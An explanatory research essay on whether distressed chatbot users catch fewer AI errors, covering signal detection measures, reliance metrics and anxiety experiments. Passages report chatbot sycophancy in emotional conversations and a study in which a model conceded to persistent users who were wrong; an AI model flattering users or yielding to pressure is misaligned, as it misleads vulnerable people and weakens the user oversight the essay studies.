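# Do Distressed Users Catch Fewer AI Errors? Emotional Load and the Limits of User Oversight

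## Emotional support, model errors and the users expected to object

User-dependent oversight is any safeguard on an AI system that works only if users notice a fault and then correct it, report it or rate it down. Chatbots rely on it heavily because the user is often the only person who sees an answer. Some users are upset when they write, and it is not known whether they catch fewer errors then than when they are calm. No published experiment appears to have varied users' emotional state and counted the errors they caught in the output of a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot.

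Suppose a parent is up at two in the morning with a ten-week-old baby whose temperature is 38.4°C. Frightened, she asks a chatbot whether to get help now or wait for the doctor's office to open. The chatbot sympathizes with her about the hard night, praises how carefully she has been watching the baby, and then tells her the threshold for urgent care is 39°C. Standard medical advice for a baby under three months puts it at 38°C.

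The model has made an error. For the parent to work as a safeguard, she now has to notice it, which means privately recognising that the number is wrong, perhaps because she half remembers a leaflet. She has to say so, in the chat or through a button. And somebody or something has to act on what she said: the chatbot corrects itself in time to help her, or the company changes something that helps the next parent. The chain can break anywhere, and from outside the breaks look alike. If she types "thank you" and closes the app, the company cannot tell whether she missed the error or saw it and was too tired to argue. (Researchers separate the two by measuring sensitivity, how well a person tells wrong answers from right ones, and criterion, how much evidence of error she needs before objecting.)

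Emotional load is the anxiety, sadness, anger or distress a person feels while using a system. It could have an effect at any point in the process. The model might give a worse answer to an upset message. Fear might keep the user from remembering the leaflet, or gratitude might make correcting the model feel rude.

Products and institutions ask users to play this part in several forms:

- Correction in the chat: the user disputes an answer and the model reconsiders it on the spot.
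- Ratings: the user presses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under the answer.
- Reports: the user sends the company a complaint about a faulty or harmful answer.
- Warnings: a notice reminds users that the system makes mistakes and leaves the checking to them.
- Human approval: a person has to sign off before an AI recommendation takes effect, as when a caseworker confirms a decision on benefits.

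Users' ratings can affect how later models are tested. On claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's chatbot Claude, pressing the thumbs button shares the conversation with the company. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) tested newer models on conversations shared this way in which older models had been sycophantic (agreeing or flattering at the expense of frankness). A conversation that nobody rates cannot enter such a test. If upset users press the button less often, which is only a guess, their conversations will be scarce in these tests.

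Warnings have a different weakness. *Health Check*, an analysis by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah of over half a million health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, ends with a typical warning that Copilot is "not a substitute for professional medical advice". This presupposes that users can see a professional. Anthropic found that some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford one.

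### Distress, busyness, support-seeking and attachment

Discussions of emotional AI use often confuse four conditions. Distress is strong emotional load. Mental load is demand on attention and working memory, and a cheerful accountant working across three spreadsheets can have a lot of it. Seeking support is the act of going to the chatbot for comfort or for advice on coping. Attachment is a bond with the system itself. The parent in the example is distressed, and she is also under mental load if the baby is crying while she types. But she is asking a medical question rather than seeking support, and she may have no attachment to the chatbot because she may never have used it before.

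The distinctions matter because a study usually measures only one of them, and readers then take it as evidence about another. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) linked 187,093 ChatGPT conversations to the users' answers on the PHQ-8, an eight-question depression scale. The scale covers the previous two weeks, so it cannot show how users felt while typing.

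Plenty of distressed people never seek support from a chatbot at all. In *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a survey of 584 adults who use generative AI, 29.3% had turned to it for emotional support or coping advice. Among those in severe distress the figure was 47.0%, so slightly more than half had not. (The survey also measured "attachment", but in the psychologist's sense of a person's habitual style in close relationships, which is a different thing from a bond with a chatbot.)

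OpenAI counts attachment and distress separately. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. The percentages match by coincidence, though some people are in both groups, and OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially because these events are so rare. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that mentions of using the chatbot for support or therapy on the Reddit forum rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025, while mentions of attachment or companionship started at 0.6% and peaked at 3.8% in April 2025. The forum's figures cover only people who choose to post about ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to how common either use or attachment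 is.

Psychologists also distinguish integral emotion, which comes from the matter the person is asking about, from incidental emotion, which comes from something unrelated. The parent's fear is integral. If she were still shaken by an argument with her sister and asked the chatbot about car insurance, her distress would be incidental, even if her heart were racing just the same. The difference matters a good deal because a person feeling integral emotion has a reason to care whether the answer is right. She may also prefer a particular answer, as the parent would like to hear that she can stay at home.

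### How common support-seeking is

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) gives the most detailed count of "affective" conversations, which are personal exchanges that people enter out of an emotional or psychological need. They include interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, and sexual or romantic roleplay. The researchers used a small Claude model to sort about 4.5 million conversations from Free and Pro accounts over thirteen days in April 2025. They excluded content creation, such as stories and blog posts, and very short roleplay. This left 131,484 affective conversations, or 2.9% of the total. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of the total.

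The 2.9% figure depends on how accurately the model classified conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that human raters labelled 100 conversations themselves and agreed with the model about the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. Small error rates matter for a category this rare. If the model had wrongly classified one in a hundred of all the other conversations as affective, about a third of the conversations in that category would not belong there.

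A larger problem for studying error detection is that Anthropic deliberately excluded information-seeking conversations. In a separate sample of 116,015 conversations, the researchers asked the model which ones were emotionally significant to the user, and 86% of those fell into one of the affective categories. The other 14% often involved medical information, dream interpretation or poetry analysis, which Anthropic classed as information-seeking. The parent's question about a temperature would most likely fall in this group. The 2.9% figure therefore undercounts the situation that most worries designers of oversight, in which an upset user asks a factual question and gets a false answer.

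In the 2025 study, "pushback" means model pushback, where Claude "pushes back against or refuses to comply with" something the user requested or said, such as a request for dangerous weight-loss advice. Anthropic reported it in fewer than 10% of companionship, counselling, advice and coaching conversations. This figure doesn't show how often users object, because the study did not count user pushback, in which a user openly disputes or corrects the model, rightly or wrongly. The 2026 guidance study did, and found it in 21% of relationship conversations. Because the two studies use nearly the same words for different behaviours, a reader could mistake the two figures for a trend.

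Other companies report similar figures, though their definitions differ. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages in data running to mid-2025. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) provides newer raw data, with messages up to September 2026 sorted by topic. In *Health Check*, emotions and wellbeing made up 3.4% of Copilot health queries in the morning and daytime and 5.2% at night, and questions about understanding symptoms also rose at night. Tolmachev and colleagues suggest that people turn to AI when they cannot easily reach a clinician or a friend, which seems to fit the parent's situation.

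Anthropic's 2026 study found a higher share, roughly 6% of a million conversations sampled in March and April of that year. The two studies' categories differ too much for this to show a doubling in twelve months. The later study counted people asking what they should do in their own lives, including about careers and money, but not people who wanted comfort and had no decision to make.

Surveys of people give far larger figures than counts of conversations. One US example is Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (February 2026). In June, 34% of US adults told Pew, for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, that they use chatbots for at least one health reason, such as understanding lab results or deciding whether to see a doctor. Many people can have affective conversations even if these make up a small share of all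 conversations. If they were spread evenly, each user would have one in about every 35 conversations. The share of conversations helps a company work out what its ratings represent, but the share of people is a better guide to how many users will at some point have to catch an error while upset.

These counts are direct evidence about use but not about error detection, because none of them measures whether the answers were factually right or whether users noticed errors.

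### Support that begins as a task

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that people often receive emotional support from chatbots without looking for it, whereas counts of support-seeking assume that they look for it. A worker asks for help with a tense email and starts venting about a colleague, someone drafting an apology text mentions how guilty they feel, or a patient preparing questions for a doctor reveals that they are anxious. In each case, the chatbot responds to the feeling as well as the task. The paper calls this support "incidental", an unfortunate term because psychologists use it differently when they classify emotions. In their usage, the worker's anger is integral rather than incidental, because it is about the email she is writing.

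In a 28-day study conducted with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day on personal, open-ended or non-personal topics. In the group with personal topics, preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. With open-ended topics the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%, and with non-personal topics they were negligible. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which compared conversations with an AI and with a human, reports that the AI's support was better only for people who had chosen it, but that preferences shifted in the same direction even without that choice.

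Neither result shows how often a routine task turns emotional. The researchers told participants in the personal-topic group what to talk about, so those conversations did not become personal on their own. For evidence that this happens, Shi and colleagues rely mainly on an analysis of a Reddit community about AI companions. Many of its members describe starting with ordinary tasks, but people who started with ordinary tasks and stayed with them would not be posting there. The argument is still plausible. If it is right, a company cannot identify its upset users from which product they opened or what their first message asked for. The person with the tense email is also relying on the chatbot for ordinary facts, such as notice periods or what a contract allows, and may not feel like checking them.

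### Two rival expectations

One hypothesis is that distress makes users worse at checking answers. Worry takes up attention and working memory, which a person needs to compare an answer with what she already knows. An upset person also wants relief, and a kind reply gives her some before she reaches the number. On this view, the parent reads 39°C, feels relieved and goes back to bed without checking it.

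It is just as easy to argue that distressed users catch more errors. Somebody asking about her own baby has far more reason to get the answer right than somebody browsing, and often has more to compare it with. Fear can also make people look for danger, so a frightened parent may distrust a soothing answer, reread it, look for the threshold elsewhere and come back to object. In Anthropic's guidance conversations, 22% of people mentioned having sought other support, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. That is compatible with cross-checking, but it does not show that anyone compared the answers.

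A little evidence counts against a strong version of the sharpening view. Anthropic cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, which found that people were very likely to adopt AI guidance in both low-stakes and high-stakes scenarios. But people can follow advice because it is good, and the adoption rate does not measure overreliance, which means accepting wrong answers. High-stakes scenarios also do not necessarily cause distress.

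Both expectations could be true of the same person. The stakes might affect how often the parent checks, while distress affects how well she checks. She might also become suspicious of every answer, including correct ones. A count of her objections would then overstate her vigilance, because some of them would be underreliance, the rejection of correct answers. Comparing worried parents with calm browsers would not separate the effects of stakes and distress, because the groups differ in both. The parent who is upset about her sister and asking about car insurance is more informative, because she is distressed but has no extra reason to care about the answer.

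## Measuring how well users catch errors

Suppose researchers show the same hundred chatbot answers to calm people and to distressed people, and the distressed people object to fewer of the wrong ones. The distressed people may be worse at recognising errors, or just more reluctant to object to any answer. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by counting caught errors alone, because the count doesn't include how often each group objected to correct answers.

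Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people perceive faint sights and sounds, gives separate measures of how well a reader can tell wrong answers from right ones and how readily she objects. It assumes that every answer arouses some suspicion, and that she objects when her suspicion is strong enough. Wrong answers arouse more suspicion on average, but some arouse less than right answers do, because a true fact can sound odd and a false fever threshold of 39°C can sound ordinary. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using the theory to study people who oversee AI, on the grounds that oversight depends on reliable error detection.

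Each judgment has one of four outcomes:

- Hit: the answer is wrong and the user objects.
- Miss: the answer is wrong and the user accepts it, which is overreliance.
- False alarm: the answer is right and the user objects, which is underreliance.
- Correct acceptance: the answer is right and the user accepts it.

The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the user objects to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that she objects to. Sensitivity (d') and criterion (c) come from these two rates:

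d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. So d' is the distance, on the user's own scale of suspicion, between the average wrong answer and the average right one. If d' is zero, she cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the point on that scale where she starts to object, measured from halfway between the two averages. If c is positive, she needs more evidence to object than she would at the halfway point.

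### Two groups that miss the same errors

The figures in this table are invented.

| Group | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm users | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Distressed group A | 40% | 8% | 1.15 | 0.83 |
| Distressed group B | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | 0.55 |

For the calm users, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(20%) is −0.84, so d' = 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09. Both distressed groups catch 40% of wrong answers, compared with 60% for the calm users. Group A's false alarm rate is also less than half that of the calm users. It tells right answers from wrong ones as well as they do, but objects less often to both. Group B objects to as many right answers as the calm users but catches fewer wrong ones, so its discrimination is worse.

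Group B's c rose from 0.29 to 0.55 because right and wrong answers moved closer together on the group's scale of suspicion, which shifted the halfway point from which c is measured. A quick reader could mistake this rise for new reluctance to object, but the unchanged false-alarm rate shows that the group still objects to right answers as readily as before. When d' falls and c rises, it is worth checking the raw rates before drawing conclusions about reluctance.

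Group A needs an easier way to object. The chatbot could ask whether its answer fits what the user has heard elsewhere, or offer a button for "this doesn't look right". If that brought the group's c back to 0.29, it would catch about 61% of the errors and object to 19% of the right answers. The same encouragement would work badly for group B, which would have to object to about 37% of the right answers to catch 60% of the errors. Group B needs help telling right answers from wrong ones, perhaps by seeing the relevant line of a medical leaflet next to the chatbot's number, or it needs a check that does not depend on the user.

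Group A's pattern occurs in real data, though the clearest case concerns language models rather than people. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) measured how readily models concede when users dispute their answers, and counted a concession to a user who was right as a hit. When users appealed to authority, GPT-6 Luna Pro conceded to 56% of those who were right and 5% of those who were wrong. When users persisted, it conceded to 83% and 21%, respectively. The d' was 1.72 in both conditions, while c fell from 0.73 to −0.07, so persistence made the model concede more often without making it any better at distinguishing users who were right from those who were wrong.

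Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found that people's problems with AI advice also differ from task to task. They reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so simply accepting more of its advice would have helped a great deal. When judging the sentiment of book reviews, people scored 88% and the AI 84%. On that task, people would have had to be far better at telling good advice from bad to match an arrangement in which a second person settled disagreements between the first person and the AI. None of these studies varied anyone's emotional state, so they support the method, but applying them to distressed users is an inference.

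A high criterion is not always a fault either. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard formula for the best one:

β* = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [(value of a correct acceptance + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

The user should object only when her level of suspicion is at least β* times as likely to arise from a wrong answer as from a right one. If one answer in twenty is wrong and the second bracket equals 1, β* is 19 and she should hardly ever object. If catching an error matters nineteen times as much as leaving a right answer alone, as it plausibly does for a question about a baby's fever, β* is 1 and she should start objecting at the halfway point, where c is zero. So group A is too slow to object to answers about the fever, but still too quick to object to answers about a restaurant's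 opening hours, where catching an error and leaving a right answer alone matter equally.

### Reading and calculating the numbers

Papers differ in what they count as a hit. Berger and colleagues count following correct advice, while Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, count calling a true headline true. Counting correct acceptances instead of caught errors as hits leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a positive c in either paper means a reluctance to accept. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, used d' to measure a different ability, how well people classified images with an AI's help.

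Small samples also cause problems. A user who catches all four wrong answers in a test has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. Peh and colleagues use a common fix, which adds half to the number of hits and one to the number of wrong answers, giving 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. They apply the same fix to false alarms. This keeps z finite, but four answers still provide little information, which is one reason sample size matters so much in this kind of experiment.

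Puebla and colleagues show how rough estimates of d' and c can be. They asked 634 people, mostly Chilean university students, to judge 32 headlines about COVID-19, half of them while holding a five-digit number in memory. When they calculated each person's scores separately from the odd-numbered and even-numbered headlines, the two values correlated at only 0.40 for d' and 0.21 for c. The memory task changed neither measure, but the headlines may have been too easy for the lost attention to matter, since participants rejected about nine in ten of the false ones. The study tested mental load and didn't directly measure the effect of distress, but it suggests that the errors in test answers should be hard enough for calm people to miss a fair number of them.

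Both formulas also assume that users' suspicion varies as much among right answers as among wrong ones. Researchers cannot test this assumption with yes-or-no judgments alone, so Puebla and colleagues recommend collecting confidence ratings too.

### What other measures hide

Most research on AI advice reports other measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 16 reported the accuracy of people's final decisions and 13 reported overreliance. In 20 of the studies, participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice, and then answered again.

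**Agreement with wrong answers** is the same as the miss rate. It is 60% for both distressed groups in the example. A person who rejects every answer gets a perfect score of 0%.

**Final accuracy** depends on both the user's judgment and how often the AI is right. Suppose every question is yes-or-no, so rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one. If half the AI's answers are wrong, calm users end up right 70% of the time, group A 66% and group B 60%. If only one in ten is wrong, the figures are 78%, 87% and 76%, and group A looks better than the calm users because it rejects fewer correct answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice raised a similar combined score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The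 paper warns against interpreting the higher score as better detection.

**Relative AI reliance** and **relative self-reliance** use the person's first answer to work out what the advice changed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out the formulas, which in words are:

Relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the AI's right answer / times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

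Relative self-reliance = times the person kept her own right answer / times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

The pair of measures improves on final accuracy because a general readiness to accept advice raises the first and lowers the second. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that a time limit lowered both measures when the advice came with an AI-written explanation. This result looks more like group B than group A.

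But relative self-reliance excludes questions that people got wrong before seeing the AI's answer, and distress could increase the number of those questions. If an AI gave 100 wrong answers, calm people might know the right answer to 60 beforehand and stick to it in 48 cases. Distressed people, too afraid to remember the leaflet, might know 30 and stick to 24. Relative self-reliance would be 80% for both groups, although the distressed people resisted half as many errors. The two-step procedure also differs from ordinary use, since the parent did not write down a fever threshold before asking for one.

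Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue, more basically, that "appropriate reliance" confuses following an AI too often with following it on the wrong occasions. They compare the real person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but on the best occasions. Discrimination loss is the gap between the person's score and the ideal decision-maker's, and reliance loss is the gap between the ideal decision-maker's score and the best possible score. This division resembles the one between d' and c, but the losses are measured in points or money, which suits tasks where some errors matter far more than others.

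**Weight of advice** applies to numerical estimates:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a worried driver expects a repair to cost $400, reads $800 in the chatbot's answer and settles on $600, the weight is 0.5. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets and found average weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 for advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. The measure ignores whether the advice is correct, so the driver's weight is 0.5 even though he moved too little if the repair really costs $800 and should not have moved at all if it costs $400.

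**Verification clicks** measure how often users open a source or run a search. They miss checks made outside the app, such as calling a relative, and don't show whether users compared what they found with the chatbot's answer. An anxious user might open five links for reassurance and read none of them closely.

**Self-reported trust** is the easiest measure to collect and probably the weakest. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on the AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would not have shown whether people were right to follow the AI.

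### Noticing an error and saying so

Langer and colleagues define response bias as the tendency to report an error given the evidence a person perceives. For a chatbot user, this covers two thresholds, one for privately deciding that an answer is wrong and another for saying so to a chatbot that has just been kind to her. In research on groups, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) make a similar distinction in *More Isn't Always Better* between informational conformity, in which people go along because they think others are more likely to be right, and normative conformity, in which they go along to avoid negative social consequences. An upset user might accept a wrong answer for either reason, but she has detected the error only in the second case.

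For each answer, researchers need to record both what the user did in the conversation and what she believed, using a separate form for her beliefs that the chatbot never receives. Suppose calm and distressed people each privately recognise 60 out of 100 wrong answers, but the calm ones dispute 45 in the chat and the distressed ones dispute 20. From the chat log alone, distress would appear to have more than halved error detection, even though both groups recognised the same number of errors. Researchers also need both records for right answers, so that they can calculate false-alarm rates for private belief and for disputes in the chat.

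The private question works best if it asks for the fact itself, such as the temperature at which a ten-week-old baby needs urgent care, because people who are asked whether they noticed a mistake can easily persuade themselves that they did. The question should come after the conversation, since asking it earlier can prompt people to look for errors they would otherwise have missed.

It matters whether users fail to notice errors or notice them but don't speak up. Noticing an error is enough to protect the parent, who can call the doctor instead, but the company learns nothing if the parent doesn't report it. Users who accept advice also don't necessarily believe it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people took AI advice despite having reservations about the system.

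### Advice without an agreed right answer

A fever threshold has a published answer, but personal and moral questions may have no single objectively correct answer, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* points out. Suppose the woman who argued with her sister asks the chatbot about the argument, and it tells her that her sister is manipulative and that she should stop calling. Her friends might disagree about whether this is bad advice, and so might two therapists. If she objects, researchers have no correct answer to use in classifying her objection as a hit or a false alarm.

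Langer and colleagues face the same difficulty with unfair AI outputs, because researchers must choose a standard of fairness before they can count errors. For advice, one option is to count only gross faults. Peh and colleagues, who work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of AI skills, propose a rule for serious failures in workplace tasks that would apply fairly well to advice. The marker must be able to point to the fault, the fault must lead the recipient to act wrongly or cause harm, and a competent person working without AI would almost never commit it. A chatbot would fail under this rule if it declared the sister a narcissist because of one text message, but not if it suggested waiting a week before calling, even if some therapists would have said three days. A person decides doubtful cases, and later markers must follow those rulings.

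This makes scoring consistent, but it excludes the subtle faults that matter most in emotional conversations, such as advice that is slightly too flattering or considers only one side. Graded scoring includes more of these faults. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses relative scores where a task allows them, based on whether following the model's advice would have improved on the person's own answer. On questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, it treats all wrong options as equally wrong. A panel could similarly rate advice relative to the user's own plan, though its members would still have to agree on what counts as an improvement.

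Disputed labels can make users seem much worse at catching errors than they are. Suppose that, for the calm users in the table, a fifth of the answers labelled wrong are really fine and a fifth of those labelled right are really faulty. Their measured hit rate drops from 60% to 52%, and their false-alarm rate rises from 20% to 28%. Measured d' falls from 1.09 to 0.63, close to group B's figure, although the users have not changed. A study that compared factual questions from calm people with relationship questions from upset people could therefore show an apparent effect of distress that came only from bad labels. Both groups have to judge the same items, and even then bad labels will shrink any real difference between them.

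A user asking about a sister she has known for thirty years may also know more than a panel that has read only a paragraph about the situation. If the user rejects advice that the panel approved, the rejection is scored as a false alarm, even though she may well be right.

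## Predicting the effect of anxiety, sadness and anger

A distressed user might be a frightened parent with a feverish baby, an angry worker writing a tense email, or a grieving person asking a chatbot how to arrange a funeral. Psychologists expect these people to treat a wrong answer differently. Roughly, fear should make people rely more on advice, sadness should make them read it more closely, and anger should make them trust their own view. The average effect across all distressed users could therefore be near zero even if individual emotions have sizeable effects in opposite directions.

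The evidence for these predictions is indirect. The experiments measured how far people followed another person's estimate or whether they could spot a liar on video. None counted the errors that emotional users caught in a language model's answers. Nearly all also used incidental emotion, meaning that researchers upset people with a film clip or a bad memory and then gave them an unrelated task, so the task lacked the stakes that come with the parent's fear.

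### Anxiety and reliance on advice

One of the two main accounts of why anxiety might weaken checking is attentional control theory, which Michael Eysenck and colleagues set out in 2007. It holds that anxiety pulls attention away from the task and toward possible threats, making it harder to ignore distractions or switch between tasks. Anxious people can often compensate by trying harder, so the theory predicts that anxiety will slow them down more than it causes mistakes. The parent might easily remember the leaflet on a quiet afternoon but fail to recall it while she is listening to the baby breathe.

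The other account is that anxiety makes people less confident in their own judgment. According to feelings-as-information theory, people treat their feelings as evidence about their situation. Anxiety feels like uncertainty and lack of control, so an anxious person may conclude that her judgment is unreliable, even when a film caused the feeling, and somebody else's answer may then look better by comparison.

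Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer (2012), in *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern*, tested the confidence account in eight experiments, which remain the most detailed work on anxiety and bad advice. Participants typically guessed how much money was in photographs of jars of coins, then wrote about a time they had felt very anxious or, in the neutral group, about how they usually spent their evenings. They then saw another person's estimate and guessed again. In Experiments 1 and 2, participants watched film clips instead of writing, and guessed strangers' weights. In Experiment 3, they heard either the theme from *Psycho* or Handel's *Water Music* while working on a very hard maths problem, with a note, supposedly from an earlier participant, on which of five solutions to choose.

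The figures below come from the version of the paper that Brooks (2013) reprinted in her doctoral dissertation, *Worry at Work*. The last column shows whether Gino was involved in collecting the data, based on what her co-authors reported to Many Co-Authors, a project that traces the data behind her joint papers.

| Experiment | People | Result measured | Neutral | Anxious | Gino involved in data collection |
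|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | Asked for advice | 72% | 90% | Yes |
| 1 | 102 | Weight of advice | 0.39 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 2 | 127 | Weight of advice | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| 3 | 79 | Chose the solution in the note | 41% | 68% | Yes |
| 4 | 122 | Weight of advice | 0.36 | 0.61 | Co-authors don't know |
| 5a | 103 | Rating of unreasonable advice, out of 7 | 3.86 | 5.29 | Co-authors don't know |
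| 5b | 189 | Gave unreasonable advice less weight | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5c | 118 | Weight of advice from an adviser right half the time | 0.11 | 0.60 | Co-authors don't know |
| 6 | 139 | Weight of advice from an adviser paid to mislead | 0.15 | 0.61 | Yes |

The first four experiments show a greater readiness to accept advice, which corresponds to a higher criterion for objecting. This readiness can help when the advice is good. The advice in Experiment 1 was within 5% of the truth, so anyone who followed it closely probably improved her guess. The paper deliberately makes no prediction about accuracy.

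The later experiments have more to do with catching errors. In Experiment 5a, neutral participants rated the quality of reasonable advice 5.44 on average and unreasonable advice 3.86. Anxious participants gave reasonable advice a similar rating, 5.56, but rated unreasonable advice almost as highly, at 5.29. They resemble distressed group B in the invented example, whose members objected to right answers as often as calm users did but let more wrong ones through.

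The researchers defined reasonable advice as the average guess of a pilot group, and unreasonable advice as a guess two standard deviations higher. Even the reasonable figure was wrong, by $2.30 on average. So the experiment tested whether people notice an implausible number, whereas an incorrect fever threshold of 39°C is plausible to anyone who doesn't know the right one.

In Experiments 5c and 6, the estimates stayed the same and only the description of the adviser changed. Neutral participants gave a weight of 0.34 to an adviser described as right 80% of the time and 0.11 to one described as right half the time, while anxious participants gave them 0.56 and 0.60 respectively. In Experiment 6, participants were told either that the adviser earned money for accuracy or that the adviser earned more when participants guessed too high. Only the neutral group discounted the adviser with the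 conflict of interest. These descriptions are rather like the notice under a chatbot's answer that it makes mistakes, and if the results hold, such a notice would help the most anxious users least.

The statistical results are less clear-cut than the summary suggests. The most important test is whether anxiety changed how differently people treated good and bad advice, and in Experiments 5b and 6 the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In Experiment 6, it reached that threshold only when the analysis was limited to people whose first guess was below the advice.

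Experiment 4 compared the two accounts of why anxiety has this effect. Participants took a Stroop test, in which they typed the colour of a word while ignoring what the word said. Mismatched words slowed the anxious group by 8.33 seconds and the neutral group by 3.85, so anxiety did impair attention. But people with worse Stroop scores did not take more advice, whereas people with lower self-confidence did, and the paper concludes that confidence is the mediator, the link through which anxiety acts. The researchers measured confidence without manipulating it, so something else could have lowered confidence and raised advice-taking together. (In the dissertation's account of Experiment 3, the printed averages even show higher confidence in the anxious group, although the text describes it as lower. This is probably a misprint.)

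Experiment 4 also did not vary the quality of the advice, so it leaves open whether poor attention explains a failure to spot bad advice. People can retrieve little from memory to help them estimate the number of coins in a jar. Attention could matter much more when they check a fever threshold, which they may be able to recall.

### The missing data behind the anxiety experiments

Brooks and Schweitzer both told Many Co-Authors that they have no data that could reproduce the published results of any of the eight experiments. They said that Gino was involved in collecting the data for five of them, and that they did not know whether she was involved for the other three. Brooks once had the raw data for Experiment 5c but no longer does.

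Findings about Gino's other work make this more than a routine worry about an old paper. *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (Carapezza, 2025) reports that an internal Harvard investigation concluded that her research on why people lie and cheat rested on falsified data. Gino denies the allegations and sued the university. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims in November 2026, but stressed that he had not decided whether she committed misconduct. Gino has since asked him to reconsider her breach-of-contract claim, and Harvard's defamation counterclaim against her is still pending, according to *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026).

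The anxiety paper was not among the four papers that Harvard investigated. The co-authors' answers do not show that anything in it is false, but they do mean that the co-authors cannot check it. The co-authors don't know Gino's role in three of the experiments. Those include 5a and 5c, the two with the clearest loss of discrimination, and not knowing her role does not clear them.

The size of the effects is another reason to want a replication. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, describing an adviser as high rather than low quality was associated with a 0.16 increase in the weight of advice. In Experiment 6, writing about an anxious memory raised the weight from 0.24 to 0.60 overall, an increase of 0.36. It would be surprising if a few minutes of writing mattered so much more than the adviser's quality.

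### Other tests of anxiety and stress

In *Influence of anxiety and the degree of benevolence on advice-taking* (2015), 127 college students watched film clips and then estimated the number of coins in a glass. Anxious students followed advice more than neutral ones. Students also followed kinder advisers more. The study found no sign that kindness worked better on anxious students, although a study of this size could easily have missed such a difference. If the two effects add up, a frightened person talking to a warm chatbot has two reasons to follow its advice.

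The same study compared 120 students with high and low trait anxiety (a lasting tendency to feel anxious) and found no difference in how much advice they took. Screening users for anxious personalities would therefore tell a company little about who was relying on the chatbot at any given moment. Neither part of the study tested whether people could tell good advice from bad.

Stress had no effect on participants' judgements in Cingl's (2018) experiment, *Social learning under acute stress*. Half of the 140 participants gave a mock job interview and then counted down from 4,578 in steps of 17 in front of two expressionless people in white coats. The others read a text aloud and counted in easy steps. The stressed group had clearly higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol and reported feeling more nervous. All participants then judged which of two bags a computer had picked, first from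 the colours of marbles drawn from it and then from other participants' guesses.

Stress had no noticeable effect on the extra weight that people gave to others' guesses. The change was 0.015 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points either way. Stress also did not make their judgments noticeably less precise.

Cingl's null result and the coin experiments may both be right, because the tasks differ. Participants in the marble task knew how many marbles of each colour the bags held, so they could work out what each draw was worth, and a loss of confidence could do less harm. They also didn't have to identify a bad adviser. The parent is probably closer to the participants in the coin experiments, since she cannot work out how far to trust a half-remembered leaflet. Still, Cingl's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that stress makes people follow others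 in all situations.

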